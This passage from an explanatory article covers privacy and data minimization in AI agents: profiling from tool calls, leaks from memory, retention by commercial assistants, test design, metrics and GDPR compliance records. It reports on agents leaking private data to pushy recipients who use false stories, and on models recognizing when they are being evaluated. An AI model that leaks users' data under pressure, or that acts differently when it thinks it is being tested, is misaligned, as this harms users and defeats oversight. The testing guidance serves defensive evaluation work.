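A minimizer that looks at one booking at a time can't detect this. It would have to measure what the new data reveals when combined with everything the company already has, which requires a list of past disclosures. That list would reveal the dialysis to anyone who obtained it, which is a good reason to keep it on the user's device.

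The agent could also use a local taxi firm and the hotel's own website, but the user would lose her single itinerary and have to contact three companies if she cancels. The agent would also have to give each company a different email address to keep them from matching their records.

### What a record of tool calls reveals

The companies that run an agent's tools can build profiles too, even if they never see the user's conversation. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, measured how much these companies could learn. The researchers invented 1,000 users with 17 attributes each, and gave every user one task each in travel, health, shopping and career learning. An agent carried out the 4,000 tasks with real tools on 25 servers, making 67,950 tool calls.

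A language model then tried to guess all 17 attributes from the record of tool calls, which contained the names and descriptions of the tools, the values the agent sent and the results it got back.

| What the model could see | Attributes guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Only the list of attributes | 17.97% |
| Calls to one server | 24.24% |
| All calls in one task | 26.25% |
| All calls in four linked tasks | 32.77% |

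The increase from one task looks small partly because the 17 attributes included a name, phone number, email address and government identifier, and the model got only 35 of 16,000 guesses at these four right. On the other 13, it was right about 34% of the time with one task's calls, compared with about 24% by guessing. It identified citizenship in 57.73% of cases and religion in 50.03%, though some of these were probably lucky guesses at common answers.

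Most of the information came from the values the agent sent. Given only the tools' details and the order of the calls, the model was right 14.53% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding the values raised its accuracy to 27.71%. Rewriting outgoing calls, as ToolMinimize does, should therefore help, but Duan and colleagues did not test any defense.

The study may overstate the risk from a single task, because a language model wrote each task with access to the user's whole profile. Real errands may reveal less about the person. But a real provider can link months of calls, while the study linked only four tasks.

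### How leaks grow with the number of tasks

An agent with memory can carry facts about its user between recipients who have no contact with each other. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 10 invented users, each with about 147 stored facts and 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. The model received all of the user's stored facts with every task.

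The violation rate is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each task five times, it reached 25.1%.

A fact that leaks once counts as leaked from then on, so this rise doesn't show that GPT-5 became more careless. If every fact had a 0.25% chance of leaking in each task, the rate would reach nearly 10% after 40 tasks without any change in the model. The same chance would give about 40% over five runs, well above the measured 25.1%, so some facts probably leak repeatedly and others hardly ever. The cumulative rate is more useful to a developer, because a landlord who learns about the user's suspended nursing license in March still knows about it in June.

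The amount of stored data also matters. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added facts that a task didn't need and kept the needed ones constant, GPT-5's violations rose steadily, while the proportion of needed facts it shared stayed the same. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found a similar effect in office assistants and tool-using agents. Both committed violations more often with memory than without it, and violations increased with longer use. Randomizing the order of the content showed that the accumulated content caused the effect, regardless of its order.

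Models often chose the right subject but included too much detail. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts it needed, along with 14.3% of the facts it should have withheld. Stricter privacy instructions reduced violations but also led GPT-5 to share fewer of the needed facts. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate of the eight models tested, at 14.8%, but shared only 43.9% of the needed facts.

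These models are now old. GPT-5 was also tested on labels it had produced, which may have raised its score. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that much of the released dataset has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

Training can improve or worsen how a model uses memory. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model's violation rate reached about 26% after 48 tasks on the same benchmark. CI-RL, the training method that rewards models for omitting listed strings, reduced the rate to about 21%, and the paper's own method kept it below 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be helpful can make it share memories more freely, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A developer therefore has to repeat the test after changing the model.

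#### Secrets that no session contained

An agent can also reveal something that the user never told it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session, she mentions the code of the program she booked. A later session includes a public directory that lists the code as a counseling program at a named clinic. When she asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent may mention the counseling.

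The researchers wrote 288 cases of this kind and tested six memory systems with the same model, Qwen3.5-9B. They instructed the model not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when the model received the full history. LangMem had the lowest rate, but in about 40% of its trials at least one of the three facts never reached the model, so its low rate may be due more to missing information than to the model withholding it.

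Yang and colleagues also tested five protections. The table shows the results for A-Mem, a system that stores memories as linked notes.

| Protection | Cases with a disclosure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| Privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Personal details masked or made vaguer | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Names and codes that link records removed | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| Only one record retrieved | 0.0% | 13.2% |
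| A second model filters the answer | 0.0% | 27.8% |

The model completed few tasks under any condition, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the completion rates themselves. Removing the links between records seems to reduce completion only slightly, but the model also refused about twice as often and gave less helpful answers to content-based tasks. The filter's higher completion rate came mainly from tasks that required the answer to omit unrelated personal details. The filter also received information about what each task allowed, and a working system would need a source for that information.

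### What commercial assistants keep

In their October 2026 audit of 30 AI products from 18 companies, Kochar and colleagues found 788 documented settings and actions that limit what a product does with data or how its AI behaves. The documentation gives a default for only 40% of them, and for only 19% of the opt-outs that users have to request from the company. A user who reads the help pages therefore often can't tell whether the assistant stores her bookings by default.

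Companies keep "temporary" chats for 24 hours to 30 days, and they also make exceptions to their usual retention periods. OpenAI may keep deleted chats beyond its 30-day deletion window to meet legal obligations, and Google keeps everything developers send to Gemini through its API, along with Gemini's replies, for 55 days to detect misuse.

The audit covered only documentation, but *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested how the free versions of five assistants behave. The researchers invented two people and gave each about 83 personal details, with unusual values that a model would be unlikely to guess. The details came up in ordinary conversations, and the assistant was never asked to remember them. The researchers then deleted the chat history, leaving only the assistant's separate memory, and checked what that memory contained. In another test they deleted everything,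 waited 48 hours and asked about the details again. The table covers four of the five assistants.

| Assistant | Details stored | Details visible to the user in memory | Direct questions answered correctly after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |

After full deletion, ChatGPT still mentioned a work visa approval and a history of ulcerative colitis, both of which would be hard to guess. The percentages are rough because the study had only two invented people. Copilot's figure after deletion was only 1.9% in a second version of the test with different conversations.

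In that second version, the users asked for help with pasted text that contained phrases such as "remember this", and Copilot stored 65.1% of the details instead of 39.8%. A clinic's letter asking patients to remember their medication list might have the same effect when a user pastes it in for a summary.

Stored details can also reach other people. Gemini was the only assistant that sent email on its own during the tests. With prompts meant to draw the details out, it included the requested detail in 31.9% of attempts, although nobody had mentioned that detail in the conversation.

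### Deciding what to keep and for how long

Under the rule Kochar and colleagues propose, an agent may store what the user submits in order to complete her task, but must delete the data when it is no longer needed for the task, unless the law requires otherwise. The same limit applies to the agent's record of its own actions, such as which services it contacted and when. The user can choose to keep more, for example an archive that she can read but the system can't use for later tasks.

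An agent that deletes personal data at the end of each task has to know when the task has ended. Suppose an agent books a restaurant table and tells the restaurant about the user's peanut allergy. The agent's work ends when the restaurant confirms the booking, but the user may need the record later if the kitchen serves her peanuts. If the agent has already deleted its message, nobody can tell whether the agent or the kitchen made the mistake. A developer could keep the full message until a few days after the dinner, then keep only the names of the fields the agent sent. That shorter record would show that the agent mentioned an allergy, but not whether it wrote "pecans" instead of "peanuts".

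Deletion is one of several ways to limit memory, and each has costs.

| Design choice | Cost in convenience | Effect on investigating errors |
|---|---|---|
| Separate memory for each purpose | The user repeats facts that several purposes need | Someone has to search several stores to reconstruct what happened |
| Deletion when the task ends | The user states her preferences again for each booking | The evidence is gone unless a short log remains |
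| A conclusion stored instead of its source | The agent can't answer new questions from the source | Nobody can check the conclusion against the source |
| Memory the user can inspect | The user spends time reading and correcting it | Errors are easier to find if the memory page is complete |

Storing medical and dining memories separately would keep the user's medical notes out of a restaurant booking, but a peanut allergy belongs in both memories. The developer has to copy it into the dining memory or have the agent ask for it. Separation can also make records ambiguous. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* describes a *CIMemories* profile that introduces a man by name and later mentions his girlfriend, using only pronouns for him. If the system stores these records separately, the later one no longer shows whose girlfriend she is, so each record has to make sense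 on its own.

If an agent stores "no peanuts" and discards the clinic's letter, the antidepressants mentioned in the letter stay out of its memory. But a stored conclusion can reveal more than any of its sources. In a third of the cases that Yang and colleagues wrote, the memory system could create the sensitive fact by merging facts from four sessions into one record. A safer system would store only conclusions that reveal less than their sources, and would ask the user before combining facts collected for different purposes.

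A memory page helps only if it shows everything the assistant has stored. In the tests by Jarin and colleagues, asking directly about individual details revealed, on average, 21.2 percentage points more than the memory users could see. A complete page also creates a risk, because anyone who shares the account can read it.

Kochar and colleagues built a prototype assistant that remembers a user's diet from one session to the next and lets her limit its memory in three ways. It can discard each session when it ends, keep an archive that she can read but that it does not recall in later sessions, or keep transcripts without using them to build a model of her. If it discards a session, it still remembers her diet until that session ends, but she has to repeat it when she asks about restaurants in a later one. The prototype shows that developers can build such settings, but the researchers did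 not study whether people would understand or use them.

These settings also may not affect the model provider's logs. In another of their prototypes, an agent researched a phone on eight publishers' websites and told each one not to keep a record. The publishers that honored the request stopped logging, but the model provider's log barely changed and still showed which publishers the agent contacted and what it asked them.

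## Testing whether an agent minimizes data

Kochar and colleagues found what remained in the model provider's log because they checked it as well as the publishers' logs. A test that covers only an agent's final message would miss this, along with any data the agent put into a tool call or fetched but didn't use.

Suppose an agent books a doctor's appointment for the user who has a peanut allergy and takes antidepressants. A developer or auditor can test it in five steps:

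1. List the agent's tasks and write down one purpose for each. "Reserve a time slot at the user's own practice" is specific enough to test, but "help with health care" isn't.
2. Have at least three people label every field in the user data store as "share", "ask" or "withhold", for each task and recipient. Fix the labels before running the agent, so that nobody can adjust them to the results.
3. Fill a copy of the store with invented data, and put a distinctive value in each place.
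4. Run the agent many times, with both cooperative and pressing recipients.
5. Search the tool results, tool calls, messages and stored memory separately.

Testers can trace a leak by putting a different value in each source. If the profile has a phone number ending in 0141 and the clinic's letter has one ending in 0142, the tester can tell which source the agent used. The values should still look ordinary, because a medicine called "TESTDRUG-7" could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

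The cooperative receptionist asks only for what the practice needs. The pushy one asks for the medication list, asks again after a refusal, and then claims that a pharmacist is waiting for it. Tests need pushy recipients as well as polite ones because a single false story more than halved the baseline agent's privacy score in the AirGapAgent experiment.

Users can also cause leaks by pressuring the agent. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested office agents that had to pass on some of the information they retrieved and withhold the rest. When the user listed sources for GPT-5 to consult without first checking them for sensitive content, the share of cases with a leak nearly doubled, and the agent passed on less of the information the recipient needed.

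| Where to look | Example of a failure in the appointment test |
|---|---|
| Tool results | The agent opens the clinic's whole letter to find the practice's phone number |
| Tool calls | The agent searches a map service for "depression clinic" |
| Messages | The agent tells the receptionist about the peanut allergy |
| Stored memory | The reason for the visit is still in memory after its deletion date |

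A text search will find a planted phone number, but not a paraphrase such as "she takes something for her mood". To catch paraphrases, a person or a language model has to read the output. If a model does it, people should check a sample of its decisions.

### Labels that people can agree on

People often disagree about when an agent should ask. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators read 156 scenarios and chose one of four responses for each, including acting, asking and refusing. Their agreement was 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. It rose to 0.54 when the only question was whether the agent should act. A tester can therefore expect raters to agree more on whether the agent may share a field freely than on whether it should ask or withhold.

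Written rules can help annotators agree, but they don't always. For *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), three annotators labelled 75 items against regulations such as the EU AI Act. They then relabelled 35 disputed items with the legal conditions written beside each one, and reached kappas of 0.73 to 0.91. These weren't privacy labels, and annotators who share a rule can agree on a wrong label. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), by contrast, two people read the same policy and judged whether agents had complied with it. Their agreement rose from 65% to 74% after the first round, but kappa was still only 0.31.

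Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, as it was for omissions in the study by Tamber and colleagues. The three annotators in *SkillPrivus* (2026) agreed 83.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48. The same could happen when raters label a user data store, since most of its fields are irrelevant to a doctor's appointment. The tester should report both kappa and percent agreement.

Someone also has to review disagreements between raters. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a person and a model labeled which permissions a task needs, and they disagreed on 20 of 60 records. The review attributed 10 of these disagreements to errors by the person and 8 to errors by the model, and found 2 ambiguous. A tester should keep the original labels, write down the reason for each change, and mark a field as "ask" if the raters can't agree.

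### The removal test

The removal test checks whether a task still succeeds without a particular field. Zhang and colleagues used it to write the labels for *PrivacyPeek*. They allowed for several minimal sets of data and checked that at least one worked.

A developer can run the test directly by deleting one field, rerunning the agent and checking the booking. It can mislead in several ways.

Two fields may serve the same purpose, like the phone number and email address in the restaurant booking. Here the practice can find the user by her patient number or her date of birth, so both look unnecessary when the tester deletes each one separately. To avoid this, the tester can leave a field out once the task has succeeded without it, then test the next one. The order of testing affects which fields remain, so the tester should start with the most sensitive. Testing 13 fields this way takes 13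 rounds, compared with 8,192 for every combination.

The test may define success too loosely. If it checks only that the agent booked a medical appointment, it will treat the reason for the visit as unnecessary, even though without it the practice may give the patient ten minutes for a problem that needs thirty. The agent might also invent a missing date of birth, and the form would accept it. The tester has to check the details of the booking as well as the confirmation.

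An agent can also fail by chance after a deletion. If it succeeds 80% of the time with all the data, it already fails one run in five, so a single failure is weak evidence that it needed the deleted data. Five failures in a row are stronger evidence, because at that failure rate they would occur in only about one in 3,000 sets of five runs.

Finally, the agent may find another copy of the deleted field. Deleting the date of birth from the profile doesn't remove it from the clinic's letter. The tester has to delete every copy and check the tool results to confirm that the agent didn't find one.

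### AgentDAM, a benchmark for web agents

In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) put most of this procedure into practice by running agents on working copies of an online shop, a Reddit-style forum and the software platform GitLab. Each task combined an instruction with a text such as a chat or an email. People wrote a short plot for the text and a list of sensitive facts that the task didn't need, and a language model expanded these into the full text. In one task, the agent had to comment on a proposed code change after reading a chat that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. The agent approved the change but mentioned the absence in its comment.

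A program checked whether the website ended up in the right state. GPT-4o then checked whether each action revealed a listed fact. Its instructions covered paraphrases, so "antihistamine" would count as revealing "medications against itching", but "Customer 1" would not count as revealing a name.

An agent using GPT-4o, given page text and screenshots, leaked in 36% of the 246 tasks and completed 46%. A privacy instruction with worked examples reduced leaks to 9% and completion to 42%. Leaks varied widely by type of task. Before the instruction, at least one model leaked in 89 of 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only 1 of 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. An overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks, so a tester should report each type of task separately.

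*AgentDAM* has two limits that a developer can avoid. The surplus facts are in the agent's context from the start, so the benchmark can't measure what data the agent chooses to collect. Its success check can also be loose. For a forum post, it may check only the title, so an empty post with the right title would pass.

### Measures and sample sizes

Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations about appointments. In each one, the practice should get 4 of the user's fields and shouldn't get 13 others. The table compares an invented agent with one that refuses everything.

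| Measure | Calculation | Agent in the example | Agent that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy score | Private fields withheld ÷ all private fields | 1,261 ÷ 1,300 = 97% | 100% |
| Utility score | Appropriate fields provided ÷ all appropriate fields | 380 ÷ 400 = 95% | 0% |
| Any-leak rate | Conversations with at least one leak ÷ all conversations | 33 ÷ 100 = 33% | 0% |
| Clean rate | Conversations with no leak and nothing missing ÷ all conversations | 55 ÷ 100 = 55% | 0% |

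The agent withholds each private field 97% of the time but leaks something in a third of conversations. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one leak among 13 fields is

$$1 - 0.97^{13} \approx 1 - 0.67 = 0.33$$

Errors may not be independent. The agent's 39 leaks could fall in 39 different conversations, or in only 3 if it reveals all 13 fields whenever it fails. In *CI-Work*, GPT-5 leaked 11.2% of sensitive items, and cases normally had four such items. If errors were independent, about 38% of cases would have a leak, but the measured rate was 27.8%, so the leaks seem to cluster. A tester should count the conversations with a leak instead of calculating that number from the privacy score.

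The number of private items in a test case also affects the results. When Fu and colleagues tested GPT-5 on cases with more items, it leaked a smaller share of the sensitive ones, but more cases had at least one leak. Adding items can therefore make an agent look better or worse, depending on the measure.

#### What a test without leaks proves

Suppose the agent never reveals the antidepressants in 300 independent runs. The highest leak rate $r$ that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

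$$(1-r)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a leak, the result supports only the claim that its leak rate is below about 1%. That could still mean up to 10,000 leaks in a million bookings. Supporting a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a leak. If the 300 runs are split evenly across ten tasks, each task has only 30 runs, which supports a limit of about 9.5% for any one task.

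The runs also have to be independent. Zharmagambetov and colleagues made their 246 tasks by generating two texts from each of 123 plots. If the tasks were independent and an agent leaked in none of them, the upper limit on its leak rate would be 1.2%. But if both texts from a plot always gave the same result, there would be only 123 independent trials, and the limit would be 2.4%. Running one invented user 300 times is a more extreme case of the same problem.

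#### Privacy without usefulness

An agent that refuses every task leaks nothing but is useless. Real models can have a milder form of this problem. In *CI-Work*, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest any-leak rate, at 15.8%, but passed on only 53.1% of the information the recipients needed, compared with 93.0% for GPT-5. In *AgentDAM*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in only 3 of 114 forum tasks but completed only 12 of them.

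The clean rate, which Tamber and colleagues use, is the share of responses that neither leak information nor leave out relevant information. In their test, GPT-5.4-mini leaked information in 28.1% of responses, compared with 34.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. But GPT-5.4-mini left out relevant information much more often, so only 44.9% of its responses were clean, compared with 57.9% for Claude. A missing phone number and a leaked diagnosis lower the clean rate equally, so a developer also needs a separate limit for serious leaks.

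### Why published rates can't be ranked

GPT-5's 11.2% and 27.8% come from the same runs of the same benchmark. Rates from different benchmarks differ in even more ways.

| Benchmark or experiment | Where it looks for surplus data | What it counts | Who set the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirGapAgent | The answer to one question | Fields | A model, with a check by the researchers |
| *AgentDAM* | Typed text and other actions | Tasks with a leak | The people who wrote the tasks |
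| *PrivacyPeek* | Tool results | Cases with surplus data | The researchers, using the removal test |
| *ArguShield* | Values in a tool call | Values sent without asking | Reviewers |
| *CI-Work* | The agent's final action | Items, and cases with a leak | A model, with a check by people |

An agent that fetches a patient's whole record but sends only her name would fail *PrivacyPeek* and pass a test that checks only outgoing data. A 3% leak rate on one benchmark is therefore not necessarily better than a 20% rate on another.

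Leak rates on the same tasks can differ widely between studies. Fu and Fu tested ArguShield on 123 web tasks from *AgentDAM*. Without protection, their agents leaked in 80% of these tasks and completed 97%. In the original study, agents leaked in 10% to 46% and completed 30% to 48%. Fu and Fu used newer models and converted web actions into lists of values. They also counted a leak when an agent sent something it should have asked about first. An agent that completes more tasks also has more chances to leak, so the higher rate doesn't show that agents became worse at privacy.

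A comparison is fair when the tasks, labels, judge and place of inspection stay the same. A developer can run the same 300 cases before and after changing a tool and compare the results. Someone choosing between two commercial agents should test both this way instead of comparing published scores.

### Invented users, model-made labels and recognizable tests

Testers invent users because collecting and sharing real people's mail for a test would violate their privacy. But invented data can be unrepresentative. Tamber and colleagues had to limit medical scenarios because all three models they used to generate data produced too many. In *CI-Work*, a model checked each invented item and revised it until its label was clear, which probably removed many of the borderline cases that real mail contains. Invented records can also be too short. GPT-5 leaked more when Fu and colleagues made the items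 longer, so a test with one-line fields may underestimate leaks from real letters. A tester can reduce this problem by copying the structure of real documents, including their length and irrelevant paragraphs, without copying anyone's data.

Labels made by models are cheaper than human labels and often reasonable. In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, the labels matched the human majority on 86.5% of 599 items, leaving about 81 mismatches. If an agent leaks 3% of private fields but 13.5% of the labels are doubtful, most of the apparent leaks could be labelling errors. Models also disagree with each other. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), thirteen models rated the privacy of 250 texts, and their agreement was only 0.54 to 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha.

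A model may also match the average person's judgments better than a particular individual's. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small trained model's agreement was 0.74 with the average human rating and 0.51 with individual raters. People's agreement with one another was 0.54. A model can therefore help draft default labels, but it can't replace asking a particular user what she wants to share.

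In the study by Tamber and colleagues, showing models some human judgments also made them agree more with each other. The average kappa between models rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks. A tester who uses a model as a judge should therefore include some human judgments in its instructions.

An agent may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones well above chance. They didn't measure whether the models shared less personal data as a result. Privacy tests can contain obvious clues. One *AgentDAM* instruction told the agent to add a code, "[TY816]", to the title of a forum post, which few real users would do. A tester can run each case with and without such clues and compare the leak rates. With users' permission,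 a developer can also check whether the types of data sent in real bookings match the test results.

### Records that show compliance

The accountability principle in Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it follows the data minimization principle. Article 30 requires most controllers to keep a record of their purposes, the types of data they process and who receives the data. If the processing is likely to create a high risk for people, Article 35 also requires an impact assessment that explains why the processing is necessary and how the controller will reduce the risks. An assistant that handles many users' health data will often need this assessment.

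Specifying a purpose for each stage, as the ICO wants organizations to do, also helps them show that they comply. Neither the GDPR nor the ICO's report requires a written reason for every field, but a list of these reasons is probably the most direct evidence that someone considered which data the task needs. The controller should keep this list with the test results and the short log of field names from each booking.

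Here is an invented record for the doctor's appointment. It assumes that the assistant's provider is the controller.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Reserve a time slot at the user's own practice |
| Recipient | The practice's reception |
| Condition for using health data | Explicit consent when she turns on medical bookings; the assistant's other functions work without it |
| Sources and tools | Selected profile fields, a calendar tool that answers yes or no, and the practice's booking service |
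| Deletion | Messages three days after the appointment; the log of field names after 90 days |
| Main risk in the impact assessment | The receptionist learns about her medication |
| Test | 300 invented users, half with a cooperative receptionist and half with a pressing one |
| Result | The medication reached the practice in none of the 150 cooperative runs and 2 of the 150 pressing runs |
| Decision | Do not release; remove access to the clinic's letters and repeat the test |

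Two leaks in 150 pressing runs is a rate of 1.3%, but with so few runs, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. The next table gives the reason for each field.

| Field | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Share | The practice books appointments by name |
| Patient number | Share | It identifies her record at the practice and reveals little elsewhere |
| Date of birth | Withhold | The patient number is enough |
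| Phone number | Share | The practice may have to move the appointment at short notice |
| Free times | Share only the times offered | The practice doesn't need to know what else she is doing |
| Reason for the visit | Ask | It affects the length of the appointment, but she may prefer a vague description |
| Antidepressants | Withhold | The receptionist doesn't need them to reserve a time, and she can discuss them with the doctor |
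| Peanut allergy | Withhold | It doesn't affect the time slot |

These decisions apply only to the receptionist. If the doctor sends a medical questionnaire before the visit, answering it is a separate task with its own purpose and table, and disclosing the antidepressants may then be necessary. The provider has to review the record when the practice changes its form, and repeat the test when the model or the tools change.
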